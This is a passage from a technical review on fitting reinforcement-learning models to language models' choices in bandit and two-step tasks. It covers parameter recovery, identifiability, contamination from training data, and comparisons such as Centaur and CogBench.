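The most direct remedy is to let the transitions change. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. Treasure on X then no longer always favors the same ship. A fixed rule stops working, but a planner who tracks the transitions can adapt. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version for trained networks in which a cue signals each reversal, so the player does not have to detect it.

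When testing a language model, the experimenter could give the ships the neutral names M and N and have M usually reach planet X for the first 50 rounds, then have N usually reach it. Once the record contains enough of the new transitions, a planner that finds treasure on X should choose N next, while a player using the old rule would choose M. The word-matching shortcut can't be used here because neither ship's name mentions a planet.

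Even with reversals, a player could in theory do well without planning by keeping a separate rule for each combination of routes and good planet, four rules instead of two. Akam and colleagues point out that this is much harder to learn from experience, but it might be easier for a language model that can reread the record than for an animal.

Outcome devaluation is an older test from animal learning. A rat learns that two levers give pellets of different flavours. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and later lets the rat press the levers without giving it any pellets. If the rat avoids the lever that gave the flavour paired with illness, its choice must depend on what the lever produces, since pressing it has never led to anything bad.

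For the two-step task, the experimenter could give each planet its own kind of treasure, then state after the history that one kind is now worthless. The next question would offer only the ships. A player who relies on stored ship values, or on a fixed rule about the last reward, would keep choosing as before, while a planner would avoid the ship that usually leads to the worthless treasure. Neutral ship names matter here too, because otherwise a network could just avoid the planet whose name appears near "worthless".

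Passing this test still would not prove full planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* studies a player that stores a table of which later states tend to follow each action. It learns the table through prediction errors, as a model-free learner would, and multiplies it by the current value of those states. It responds correctly to devaluation without simulating future steps. In a two-step game, its calculation is nearly the same as the planner's, so telling them apart would require longer sequences of choices.

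*Been There, Done That* (2018) adds a cue to each second-stage visit, some of which are reminders of a particular earlier round. A player can use either running values or what happened in that earlier round, with or without planning, which makes four strategies. A language model has every round in its prompt, so it could realistically look up a single past event, but the standard hybrid model has no term for this.

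All these versions need longer runs than those in Binz and Schulz's study and *CogBench*. A 20-round run has 19 pairs of neighbouring rounds. In about 30% of these pairs, the first round has a rare transition, and about half of those first rounds end in treasure, so each run has only about three of the most informative cases. A participant in Daw and colleagues' study met about 30. Pooling short runs gives more cases, but we still cannot see how a player adapts to a reversal in round 50, or whether the influence of old rounds fades.

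Distinguishing a planner from a latent-state player takes far more data. Akam and colleagues did so by model comparison, using ten simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds each, and expected it to be harder in real experiments. They suggested using brain recordings when choices alone can't distinguish the two. For a language model, the equivalent is recording its internal activity, as researchers have done with Llama.

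## Parameter recovery and identifiability

Akam and colleagues could estimate how much data it takes to distinguish a planner from its imitators because they had simulated the agents and knew which was which. Analysts can test any learning model this way. Parameter recovery means simulating choices from known parameters and checking that the fit returns them. Model recovery means simulating choices from each candidate model and checking that model comparison picks the one that produced the data. A posterior predictive check instead starts from the real data. The analyst simulates new runs from the fitted parameters and checks whether they behave like the real ones.

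These checks are closely related to identifiability, which is whether the data could in principle distinguish one parameter setting from another. Sometimes no amount of data would be enough, which is why analysts have to fix the scale of the rewards before they estimate an inverse temperature. More often, enough data would distinguish two settings, but a run of 100 rounds is too short.

### The procedure

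Wilson and Collins give steps that amount to the following:

1. Fit the model to the real runs and note the range of the estimates. If there are no data yet, use the range from earlier studies, or a wide one for a new model.
2. Draw parameter values from that range, independently of each other.
3. Simulate runs with the real experiment's number of rounds and reward schedule.
4. Fit the simulated runs with the same code, priors and bounds as the real ones.
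5. Plot the recovered values against the true ones, and the recovered parameters against each other.
6. Simulate from every candidate model, fit all the candidates to each dataset, and count how often each one wins.
7. Simulate the winning model with the parameters fitted to the real runs, and compare its learning curves and switching with the real ones.

In step 5, a weak correlation or a consistent shift means there is a bug or too little data. If two parameters were independent in the simulation but their fitted values are correlated, errors in one estimate are offsetting errors in the other.

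Wilson and Collins tested parameter recovery for the Rescorla-Wagner model in 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 rounds each, with two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time. Recovery was fairly good, and best for inverse temperatures between 1 and 10. Outside that range, estimates of the learning rate were also worse. Very high inverse temperatures are hard to recover because they all produce nearly the same choices. Many language-model runs have only about 100 rounds, so this result is weak evidence about how well parameters can be recovered from them.

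Step 6 produces a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that each model is selected when a particular model generated the data. Analysts of real data need the probability that a model generated the data given that it was selected. Wilson and Collins call the table of these probabilities the inversion matrix, and it can differ a lot from the confusion matrix. In their noisier simulations, BIC always selected the right model for players that chose at random, but did so only 30% of the time for players with both reward learning and a choice kernel. Yet when BIC selected the random model, the chance that this model had generated the data was only 54%, against 97% for the combined model. Because of its penalty on complexity, BIC had assigned much of the complex players' data to simpler models. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*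 (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its comparison recovered the right model for 68% to 98% of simulated datasets, depending on the model, but when one of the three models with the lowest rates was selected, this was still strong evidence that it had generated the data.

Step 7 can catch errors that don't show up in the likelihood. In another of Wilson and Collins's examples, one simulated learner used the picture on the screen to decide what to do and another ignored it. The picture-using model gave higher probabilities to the choices of the learner that ignored the picture than to those of the learner that used it, because the first chose less noisily. When they simulated the fitted model, it learned far better than the learner that ignored the picture, which showed that the model was wrong for that learner. Language models often choose with little noise, so the same error can easily occur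 with them.

### Learning rate against inverse temperature

The best-known trade-off in these fits is between the learning rate and the inverse temperature. Suppose a player starts with both options at zero and then wins repeatedly on A, with each win worth 1. Its preference for A depends on the decision strength, $\beta V(A)$. A slow learner that follows its values strictly and a faster learner that follows them loosely start out almost the same:

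| Wins on A | Strength, $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=10$ | Strength, $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=5$ | Chance of A, slow learner | Chance of A, fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 2.26 | 2.05 | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 4.01 | 3.26 | 98.2% | 96.3% |

An analyst would need about 32,000 choices made after exactly two wins before the true setting could be expected to fit better by 2 log-likelihood units (odds of about 7 to 1). With choices made after ten wins, about 300 would be enough.

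Zhu and colleagues give a formula that explains the pattern. In the models they study, a reward from $k$ steps ago adds

$$\alpha\beta(1-\alpha)^k$$

to the decision strength. In the Rescorla-Wagner model the same formula holds with $k$ counted in choices of that option. The latest reward reveals only the product $\alpha\beta$, which is 0.5 for both players in the table. To separate the two parameters, the data have to show how quickly a reward's influence fades. After ten further choices, the slow learner keeps 60% of it and the fast learner 35%.

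Short runs and stable rewards therefore tend to allow more precise estimates of the product of the learning rate $\alpha$ and inverse temperature $\beta$ than of either parameter alone. Someone comparing two language models could find a large difference in learning rate and an opposite difference in inverse temperature even when the models respond to rewards almost identically. DeepSeek's unstable estimates in Wang and colleagues' reversal study illustrate this risk. Reporting $\alpha\beta$ alongside the separate estimates would reveal the similarity.

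Leaving a bias out of the model can also distort the estimates of the learning rate and inverse temperature. Wilson and Collins simulated players who preferred one side, each playing ten blocks of 50 rounds. A fit without a term for that preference recovered both parameters poorly, and adding the term greatly improved recovery. The same problem could affect the two-machine task used by Zhang and colleagues. The prompt always called the machines 1 and 2, in that order, and the fitted equations had no term for a preferred label or position. Since each machine was equally likely to be the better one, a language model that favoured machine 1 would look noisier than it was.

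### Choices without noise

Replies at a decoding temperature of zero are deterministic, so any choice to which the fitted equations assign a low probability is a failure of the equations. If the equations give the chosen option the highest value in every round, as in the earlier three-round example, the best-fitting inverse temperature is infinite, and the analyst's prior or upper bound determines the estimate. The table shows this for a player who always takes the higher-valued option, with a value difference of 0.5 in every round. The last column uses the gamma prior from Schubert and colleagues.

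| Choices in the fit | No prior or bound | Upper bound of 5 | Gamma prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Infinite | 5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | Infinite | 5 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | Infinite | 5 | 15.8 |

The player is the same in every row, but with the gamma prior its estimated inverse temperature rises by about 4.6 with each tenfold increase in data. A difference between two studies could therefore reflect only the length of their runs. A hard bound hides this problem because the estimate is the same each time, as in Wang and colleagues' study, which capped the inverse temperature at 5.

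Real runs usually contain a few choices that the equations predict incorrectly, which keeps the estimate finite. Even so, Hayes and colleagues found an average of 20.2 in the training rounds of their five tasks, which is twice the upper end of the range in which Wilson and Collins found good recovery. Pooling 30 runs for each estimate helps, but only a recovery test with values near 20 would show whether it helps enough.

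Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic about nearly deterministic players. They expect even simple methods to estimate these players' values and parameters well. Their simulations did not go far toward determinism, since the inverse temperature was at most 5 with two options and 10 with ten. The two views are easier to reconcile if values and parameters are considered separately. When choices have little noise, it is clear which option the player values more, but there are few near-ties from which to estimate by how much.

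### Runs are not individuals

Runs of one language model share a network and a prompt, so an error bar across them shows only how much the average might change with new rewards and new sampling. At temperature zero, the runs may not even be separate observations. Suppose every run uses the same labels and order, and each round ends in a win or a loss on the chosen option. Then the first choice is the same in every run, and there are only two possible histories before the second choice, four before the third and eight before the fourth. Two hundred runs record 800 choices in the first four rounds, but in response to at most 15 different prompts. A likelihood that treats all 800 as independent greatly overstates the evidence about early learning, where a learning rate has some of its clearest effects. Drawing new labels for each run reduces the duplication.

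Zhang and colleagues' drifting task is similarly limited because the 15 runs of each language model used only three reward sequences, all generated in advance. The spread between runs therefore reflects only three environments. Zhang and colleagues also compared choice rules by how well each predicted a run left out of the fit. With human data, this tests prediction for a new person, but a language model's left-out run comes from the same network with the same prompt.

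Finding out whether a result depends on the prompt's wording requires testing several wordings. For example, a fitted learning rate might vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 between reasonable prompts and another 0.1 between runs of the same prompt. With 200 runs of a single prompt, the usual standard error would be 0.007, but the true uncertainty about the average over prompts would be 0.1. Spreading the same 200 runs over 20 prompts would cut the true uncertainty to about 0.023. This much variation between prompts is plausible, given how much the layout of the record changed GPT-4 Turbo's choices in Hayes and colleagues' earlier study.

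Pooling runs creates a different problem, because one network can follow different strategies depending on its early luck. If half the runs switch after every loss and the other half never do, the pooled data show switching after 50% of losses, and a model fitted to them would describe a noisy player even though no run was noisy. Counting the switches in each run would reveal the mixture. With 20 losses per run, every count would be 0 or 20, whereas nearly all the counts would fall between 4 and 16 if each run switched after a loss with 50% probability.

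Fitting each run separately keeps the two groups distinct, as long as the analyst reports the distribution of estimates and not only the average. A hierarchical fit may merge them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed that run-level parameters follow a normal distribution, which has a single peak and pulls estimates towards the mean.

### Runs that stop being informative

Once a language model settles on one option, later rounds add little information about decision strength. A choice is most informative when the model is about equally likely to pick either option. The information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the choice. This factor is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 for one made with 99% probability. If a model settles in round 5 of a 100-round run and then makes each choice with 99% probability, the remaining 95 choices may provide about as much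 information as four even ones.

The experimenter can fix this by reversing the rewards, dictating some of the choices as in the horizon task, or starting many short games, but not by adding more rounds of the same game. Zhu and colleagues' mouse data came from a task that reversed the rewards three times in a session of about 100 choices, so the animals had to keep learning.

Learning parameters are also hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random, because their choices hardly depend on what they have learned. Guiomar and colleagues report successful recovery in general but warn that their memory parameter is weakly identifiable for these players.

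### Checks that are easier with a language model

Experimenters can produce as many runs as their budget allows, so they can use the recovery test to set the sample size. If simulations show that detecting a given difference between two models takes 2,000 choices, collecting 2,000 is realistic. Psychologists usually have to start with the number of people they can recruit and work out which effects they can hope to detect.

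Editing the record in the prompt, which can help to identify the cause of repetition, also gives a direct way around the trade-off between learning rate and inverse temperature. Take a record of past plays and make a second copy in which one win on A becomes a loss. In the standard model, the log odds of choosing A then fall by

$$L_k = \alpha\beta(1-\alpha)^k$$

where $k$ is the number of times the player has chosen A since that play. Taking logarithms gives

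$$\ln L_k = \ln(\alpha\beta) + k\ln(1-\alpha)$$

so a plot of $\ln L_k$ against $k$ is a straight line. Its slope gives the learning rate, and its height at $k=0$ then gives the inverse temperature. For the two players in the earlier table, changing the latest outcome shifts the log odds by 0.5 in both cases. Changing the outcome ten choices earlier shifts them by 0.30 for the slow learner and 0.17 for the fast one.

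Zhu and colleagues describe the same logarithmic regression in an appendix as one way to recover parameters from fitted reward weights. They decided against it partly because weights close to zero have very large negative logarithms, which cause numerical problems. With designed histories, the experimenter can avoid this problem by using only lags at which the shift is large enough to measure.

This procedure also tests the model. If the points don't fall on a line, no constant learning rate describes the network, even though an ordinary fit will still return a number. A network that counts all past wins equally would give a flat line, and one would infer a learning rate near zero. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, an article on interpreting fitted parameters in neuroscience, supports this kind of cross-check. It describes a task designed so that learning rates could be computed directly from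 single trials, and argues that agreement between direct measures and fitted parameters helps justify the usual interpretation of those parameters.

When the provider exposes token probabilities, the experimenter can read the log odds from a single reply. Otherwise, the experimenter has to estimate them by sampling many replies, which is tedious but possible. Near even odds, separating shifts of 0.30 and 0.17 by two standard errors would take about 2,000 replies to each version of the record.

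Token probabilities can improve an ordinary fit too. If the network gives option $a$ a probability of $q_t(a)$ in round $t$, the analyst can choose the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_t\sum_a q_t(a)\log p_t(a)$$

instead of scoring only the letter that came out. This uses the whole distribution at every step, so a change from 99% to 90% counts even when the reply stays the same. It also solves much of the problem at temperature zero, because the network still has a definite preference between the letters even though the program always takes the top one. The fitted inverse temperature then describes how steeply that preference rises with learned value.

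The same answer may correspond to several tokens, for example with and without a leading space, so the analyst should add up their probabilities and then rescale over the allowed options. These probabilities also include any preference for an option's letter or position. If the language model reasons before it answers, the final token mostly repeats a decision already reached in the reasoning, so its probability will be close to 0 or 1. The relevant distribution is then the average of the answer probabilities over many separately sampled chains of reasoning.

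Calculating BIC requires the number of independent choices, which cannot be determined from a set of probabilities. It is better to compare models by how well they predict the probabilities for new histories.

### What the published studies checked

Published fits to language models vary widely in what they report. Schubert and colleagues describe no recovery test in their methods section. A habit of repeating choices can look like asymmetric learning rates, so a useful test would simulate learners with equal learning rates and such a habit, each making 96 choices, and count how often model comparison selects the model with two learning rates.

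Hayes and colleagues tested model recovery. Like Sohail and colleagues, they also compared their fitted models' predictions with the real choices. In Hayes and colleagues' comparison, the model without relative encoding reproduced the direction of some biases but not their size, which gives a reason beyond the BIC scores to prefer relative encoding.

Zhang and colleagues give a proof of identifiability and a recovery test. The proof shows that different choice parameters imply different choice probabilities, provided the values, uncertainties and previous choices vary in sufficiently different ways. It takes the values and uncertainties as given, which is legitimate here because they fixed all the learning parameters, so it doesn't cover a fit that also estimates a learning rate.

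The recovery test used 100 simulated players over 300 rounds of the drifting task and recovered the group averages to within about 2%. The simulated players had human-like parameters, with an average uncertainty bonus of 0.88. The language models' fitted bonuses on that task ranged from −2.5 to −10.5, and each came from 15 runs. The test shows that the code works and that the human estimates are plausible, but not how precise the language-model estimates are.

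They also fitted their equations to three standard bandit algorithms, a more demanding test because none of these algorithms follows the equations. All three appeared to have a built-in tendency to repeat choices, which none of them has. The algorithms repeat choices because they usually pick whichever option looks best, and that option seldom changes from one round to the next. A positive repetition bonus for a language model could arise in the same way.

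Some of the most useful technical work has not yet involved language models. Ostwald and colleagues validated their models by parameter and model recovery before applying them to people. Zhu and colleagues tested their fitting method on simulated players and on 64 sessions from nine mice. Their method relaxes the original model's assumption that a reward's influence fades by a constant fraction, and requires only that the influence never grow with age. This makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the true optimum, which bounds how well any setting of the original model can fit. If an ordinary fit comes close to the bound, no other setting would fit much better.

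However, coming close to the bound does not make the parameters unique. In their largest simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that methods that predicted the choices about equally well differed in how accurately they recovered the parameters. They infer that several parameter settings could have produced the same behaviour.

The method's speed would help most with recovery tests, which need thousands of fits. In the simplest setting, a fit took around a tenth of a second, including the step that recovers the parameters, while Bayesian sampling took 1.4 seconds but was somewhat more accurate. Ten thousand fits would therefore take about 17 minutes instead of nearly four hours. The shortcut of using only the last five outcomes needs rechecking for language models. Using more outcomes barely improved the fit for the mice, but a language model has the whole record in its prompt and may use much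 older outcomes.

### A minimum reporting standard

A reader can judge a fit to a language model's choices if the paper reports at least the following:

1. **The set-up.** The exact model version, full prompt, decoding settings and rule for invalid replies, along with the reward coding, starting values, priors and bounds used in the fit.
2. **Estimates at the limits.** How many estimates lie at or near a bound, and how much the results change under a different prior or bound.
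3. **Parameter recovery at the language model's own values.** The simulations should match the real number of runs and rounds, and the paper should show how the errors in different parameters correlate. If learning rate and inverse temperature trade off, it should report their product too.
4. **Model recovery with serious rivals.** The candidates should include a choice kernel and a position term, and the paper should give both the confusion matrix and the inversion matrix.
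5. **Simulated behaviour.** Learning curves and switching after wins and losses, for real and simulated runs, with early and late rounds shown separately.
6. **The spread across runs.** A plot of every run's estimates, the number of runs that each model fits best, and, at temperature zero, the number of distinct prompts behind the choices.
7. **Variation across prompts.** Results for several wordings, labels and orders, with error bars that include the differences between them whenever the conclusion is about the language model in general.
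8. **The data.** Every prompt and reply, the token probabilities if the provider exposes them, and the code for the fits and simulations.

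## Familiarity with classic experiments from training data

Recovery tests show whether fitting can recover the right parameters from a run, but they assume that the choices came from learning during that run. A language model's training data may also have included descriptions of the experiment. Papers and textbooks describe the well-known tasks in detail, including the winning strategy and what people usually do. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests classic psychological effects in language-model agents, calls these agents strange test subjects for this reason.

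### What a model could remember

A model could remember how the task works, which strategy wins, or how people behaved in it. It could also simply recognise that it is in an experiment. Each would affect the fitted parameters differently:

| What the model recalls or recognises | Learning rate | Asymmetry | Model-based weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's structure | Low if it expects fixed odds, high if it expects a reversal | Apparent optimism if its learning rate falls during the run | High from the first rounds |
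| The winning strategy | Depends on the strategy; low for careful averaging | Apparent optimism if it settles on an early winner | Near 1 |
| Published human results | Near the human estimates | Good outcomes count for more | Between 0 and 1, as in people |
| That this is a test | Hard to predict | Larger if it acts out a known bias, smaller if it tries to look rational | Higher if it reasons more carefully |

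If a language model remembers good advice from its training data and carefully averages the outcomes it has seen, fitting a reinforcement-learning model with a constant learning rate can make it look optimistically biased even though it isn't. Godara's simulations showed this effect in a similar player.

A language model's memory of the strategy is easiest to detect before it receives any feedback. Textbooks describe decks C and D of the Iowa Gambling Task as the good ones, so a model could prefer them on its first draw. If the experimenter keeps the original letters, some of that initial preference will be misattributed to learning when the equations are fitted. Randomly assigning new letters to the decks removes this cue.

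GPT-3's answers to famous written puzzles look like a mixture of remembered solutions and remembered human mistakes. Binz and Schulz gave it 12 of these puzzles. It solved six, and its other answers were all mistakes that people commonly make. It solved Wason's card puzzle, which most people get wrong. But it made the usual human mistake on a puzzle about a politically active woman named Linda, judging "bank teller and feminist" more likely than "bank teller".

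Small changes to the questions then led GPT-3 to give answers that no careful reader would give. In one prompt, 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, but GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%. It also gave the common wrong answer to a question about the price of a bat and a ball after a changed word had made the question meaningless.

### Generated tasks are still recognisable

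*CogBench* argues that data leakage is less of a concern for experiments that a program generates afresh. This is true of the particular rewards, which the model can't have seen in training, but the structure of the task stays the same. *CogBench* uses seven canonical tasks, including the horizon task and the two-step task. Schubert and colleagues gave Claude the same 25% and 75% chances of winning that Lefebvre and colleagues had given people. Stories about planets and treasure recur across studies, and one of Austin and colleagues' prompts states that the model faces a three-armed bandit problem.

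A standard check for contamination misses this kind of knowledge. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, applied a method called LogProber to the text of 160 psychology experiments. It adds up the log-probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a prompt and fits a curve to the running total after $x$ tokens:

$$f(x) = -A\,(1-e^{-Bx})$$

If the model has memorised the text, it soon becomes nearly certain of every next token, so the total stops falling early and $B$ is high. None of the experiments reached the threshold of $\log B \geq 1$. However, the researchers had written these transcriptions themselves, so the model was unlikely to have memorised them word for word, and a model can know how the two-step task works without having memorised a sentence about it.

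*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tests recognition more directly by presenting each effect in its textbook form and in a form with the same structure but invented content. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the paradigm. This is consistent with recognition, but the name can also act as an instruction. For example, telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment hints that it should conform, whether or not it has read about Solomon Asch's original experiment. The result concerns effects such as conformity, so it is only indirect evidence about learning rates.

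Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that language models differed greatly from one another in their responses to novel items. If models agree with people and with each other mainly on well-known material, overlap in their training text is a plausible reason.

Existing results on bandit tasks fit poorly with the idea that models simply imitate people. GPT-3 showed little of the directed exploration for which the horizon task is known, and the prominent models in *CogBench* mostly lacked human-like exploration too. Almost all the *CogBench* models had a very strong optimism bias, and Claude v1.3's learning rates were much further apart than people's. This doesn't rule out imitation, because a model trained on text that says only that people favour good news might exaggerate the bias. But Schubert and colleagues found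 the same asymmetry in small transformers trained only on generated games, so familiarity with the experiments isn't necessary to produce it.

Researchers need access to a model's training data to know which experiments it covers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that the precise contents of Llama 3.1's training data are not public. The OLMo models' training data is published, so a researcher could count the passages about each paradigm and check whether the effects are stronger for paradigms with more passages. Training two copies of a small model, one without those passages, would be better evidence, because the number of passages also reflects how common similar situations are in ordinary text.

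### Centaur, where the exposure is deliberate

Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Its written instructions closely follow those of the original studies. The collection includes several horizon and two-step experiments, as well as Lefebvre and colleagues' task on unequal learning. If Centaur behaves like a person in these tasks, the obvious explanation is that it is imitating the human choices it was trained on.

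Centaur's developers tested whether it depended on the familiar stories by using a two-step experiment about magic carpets, which was not in Psych-101. Given a person's earlier choices, Centaur assigned the next one a typical probability of 60%, compared with 53% for Llama and 54% for a reinforcement-learning model fitted to a spaceship version. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, measured 59% to 62% for Centaur on the three two-step experiments in its training collection. The new story therefore reduced Centaur's predictive accuracy little, if at all. But the magic-carpet version keeps the task's structure, so the test can't show whether Centaur worked that structure out from the prompt or carried it over from training.

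On those three experiments, Llama 70B without the extra training reached only about 54%, roughly the same as the reinforcement-learning model. This suggests that any detailed information about how people play that it may have retained from ordinary pretraining did little to improve its predictions. However, published papers mostly report averages, which are of limited help in predicting one person's next choice.

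*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that Centaur's fit to human two-step choices is unremarkable. Five general models that could look up the task's reward scheme reached about 56% to 58% accuracy. When the researchers removed the current round's reward from the retrieved information, Llama 4 Maverick fell to 51% and GPT-5.1 to 50%, the level expected from guessing. The retrieved information probably explains most of the near-match with Centaur, so the comparison reveals little about what these models or Centaur learned in training.

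In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu raise the more serious objection that Centaur may ignore the task and predict from the sequence of choices alone. Centaur still beat specialised cognitive models when the prompt contained no psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models without the choice history.

Oh and Gobet tested the objection on smaller models they trained on Psych-101. They removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained.

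| What the prompt still contained | Advantage over guessing that survived |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Choices and trial layout, with the content of stimuli and feedback masked | −12% |
| A minimal instruction and the choices | −26% |

They conclude that choice history is not enough. Xie and Zhu's result held up in the two sequential tasks that both studies covered, but not on average.

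The negative values exaggerate how much the missing content contributed. A well-calibrated model that merely lacked information would do no worse than guessing. To do worse, a model has to make confident wrong predictions, and these models probably did so partly because the masked prompts looked unlike anything in their training. The small loss from removing the instructions is more relevant to familiarity. The models could evidently identify the type of game from the layout of the trials, which supports the worry that freshly generated rewards do not disguise a task.

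### Predicting a player and playing alone

Centaur's exposure to these tasks did not reliably make it play them as people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* compared Centaur's next-choice predictions with its free-running behaviour, in which each of its own choices goes back into the prompt. In the reversal task described earlier, Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner (learning rate 0.5, inverse temperature 2.5) better than Llama 70B did. But when the models played on their own, Llama adapted more like the simulated learner. Centaur's reversals were weak, with some runs never switching and others hovering between 40% and 60%, as if choosing at random.

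Centaur's training included reversals, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for its behavior in the reversal task. More likely, training on human records rewards a model for expecting repetition. When the model follows an adaptive player, the player's switches keep correcting this expectation. When it plays alone, it lacks that correction, so a slight tendency to repeat can grow as each repeat makes another more likely. The test had no human players in the reversal task, so it can't show how far Centaur's behavior there was from people's.

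The horizon task did have human data, from 31 people, but the two teams disagree about how closely Centaur matched it. Binz and colleagues reported that free-running Centaur earned about as much as people and sought information to a similar degree. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* reported that Centaur showed neither the difference between short and long games seen in people nor a comparable rise in good choices over the course of a long game. The two analyses measured different things, and both could be right if Centaur tends to choose unfamiliar options about equally in short and long games. It would then have an information bonus similar to people's without the strategy that the task is meant to detect.

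Centaur also made more errors than people in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. It both kept to old rules and abandoned correct ones too often.

### A disguised bandit, worked through

A language model that keeps choosing rewarded options may be learning from the outcomes so far, or it may be repeating a strategy for bandit tasks from its training data. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs a task in which that strategy does poorly and a cover story that does not resemble a bandit task.

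In the familiar story, the player chooses between two slot machines in a casino. In the disguised one, a clerk sends each form to one of two desks, and it comes back stamped or unstamped. The office wants as many stamped forms as possible. Both prompts use the same record layout, random labels, and statement that earlier results may affect later ones.

The game has one of two hidden rules. Under both, one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. Under the stable rule, each option's rate never changes. Under the exhausting rule, after a success the option just chosen has the 20% rate and the other has the 80% rate, while a failure changes nothing. The table gives long-run success rates.

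| Strategy | Stable rule | Exhausting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Settle on the first option that succeeds | 71% | 20% |
| Repeat after a success, change after a failure | 68% | 47% |
| Choose at random | 50% | 50% |
| Change after a success, repeat after a failure | 32% | 80% |

In the main test, the experimenter prepares the records in advance so that experience is the same in both stories. Each record contains 40 random choices under the exhausting rule and ends with a success. On average, about ten earlier successes are followed by the same choice, which succeeds about twice, and about ten by the other choice, which succeeds about eight times. Any model that uses the record therefore has evidence against repeating a choice that has just succeeded. The experimenter then asks for the next choice and counts how often the model repeats the last one.

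A simple count is better here than a fitted learning rate. In the Rescorla-Wagner equations, a success can only raise an option's value, so the equations can't represent a player who leaves an option because it succeeded.

A disguise can also add its own expectations. A story about fishing, for instance, might suggest that a good catch leaves fewer fish. The experimenter writes 20 versions of each story and asks the model, in separate conversations, which known experiment each version resembles and whether one success makes another more likely. Disguises that the model identifies must be discarded, and the two sets of stories should lead to similar expectations about success. If the repetition rate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, using 20 versions of each story gives the difference between the stories a standard error of about 3 points, or slightly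 more with sampling error included.

Another version of the disguised prompt includes a sentence identifying the task as a two-armed bandit task. The control version uses an invented name instead.

| Result | Bearing on familiarity |
|---|---|
| More repetition in the casino story, after identical records | For: the story brings in a strategy that the record contradicts |
| Mostly changes after a success, in both stories | Against: the model follows the record |
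| Equally frequent repetition in both stories | Against an effect of the story, but the model may recognise a bandit in any story |
| The real name increases repetition and the invented name does not | For, unless the name works as an instruction |

If the model repeats successful choices equally often, the result is the hardest to interpret, because the model could also do this out of a general habit of repeating success or because it failed to notice the pattern. Stating in the prompt that a success exhausts the option helps separate these explanations. A model that then switches after each success had probably just failed to infer the rule. If it keeps repeating, inference was not the problem, and showing it the same records with no successes would test whether it repeats choices regardless of their outcomes.

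The analyst uses the stable rule to test the fitted parameters. The model plays complete runs in both the casino story and the desk story, and the analyst fits two learning rates together with a choice kernel. If the optimistic asymmetry appears in the casino story and is smaller in the desk story, familiarity is probably contributing to it. If it is equally large in both, the casino story is not the cause.

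## Effects of model size, instruction tuning, RLHF and reasoning on fitted parameters

A language model learns about casinos and slot machines mostly in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. Developers then train the resulting base model further. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests followed by good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the weights to produce replies that people rate highly. In extended reasoning, the model writes out its working at length before it answers, a skill developers usually train by rewarding correct final answers.

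Instruction tuning, RLHF and reasoning training could each change a fitted learning rate or inverse temperature. The cleanest test is to fit the same equations to a base model and its tuned version, because the two share their architecture, size and pretraining text. GPT-4 and Llama 2 differ in all three, so a difference between their fitted parameters can't be attributed to tuning alone.

Tuned models are designed for prompts in a chat format and base models for plain text, so the experimenter should run both models in both formats, even when they are a matched pair. Tuning may also just widen the gaps between the network's scores for the options. If it doubled every gap, the fitted inverse temperature at a decoding temperature of 1 would double and the learning rate would stay the same. At a decoding temperature of 0, the choices would not change.

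### The ten metrics of CogBench

The widest early comparison of language models on such tasks was *CogBench*, which tested 35 models from 2023 and earlier on seven experiments at a decoding temperature of 0.

| Task | Metric | How it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior odds; weight on new evidence | Regression on the log odds of the stated probability |
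| Horizon task | Directed exploration; random exploration | Regression comparing short and long games |
| Two machines that swap payoffs | Metacognition | Match between stated confidence and accuracy |
| Four casinos | Learning rate; optimism bias | Fitted Rescorla-Wagner models |
| Two-step task | Model-basedness | Interaction of reward and transition |
| Money now or later | Temporal discounting | Score from 0 to 19 |
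| Inflating a balloon that may burst | Risk taking | Average number of attempts to inflate |

Only the learning rate and the optimism bias come from a reinforcement-learning model. Each language model played the four-casino game in ten runs of 96 visits. The analysts first fitted a single learning rate by maximum likelihood. They then fitted separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors and calculated the optimism bias as the positive rate minus the negative rate. The fitted equations had no term for repetition, so a habit of repeating choices could inflate the bias. Careful counting could also inflate it.

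*CogBench* rescales every metric so that a random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1. This can produce very large scores. In the experiments described earlier, the two learning rates differed by 0.14 in people and by 0.77 in Claude v1.3. If the average difference for random players is about zero, Claude would score about 5.5.

GPT-4 and Claude-1 matched human scores in five of the six tasks with a performance measure. But none of the seven well-known models the paper examines most closely behaved like people on most of the behavioural metrics.

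### Size and human feedback across 35 models

The study then used multilevel regressions to test which features of a language model predict its scores. The regressions grouped all fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so that a dozen variants of Llama 2 did not count as a dozen unrelated models.

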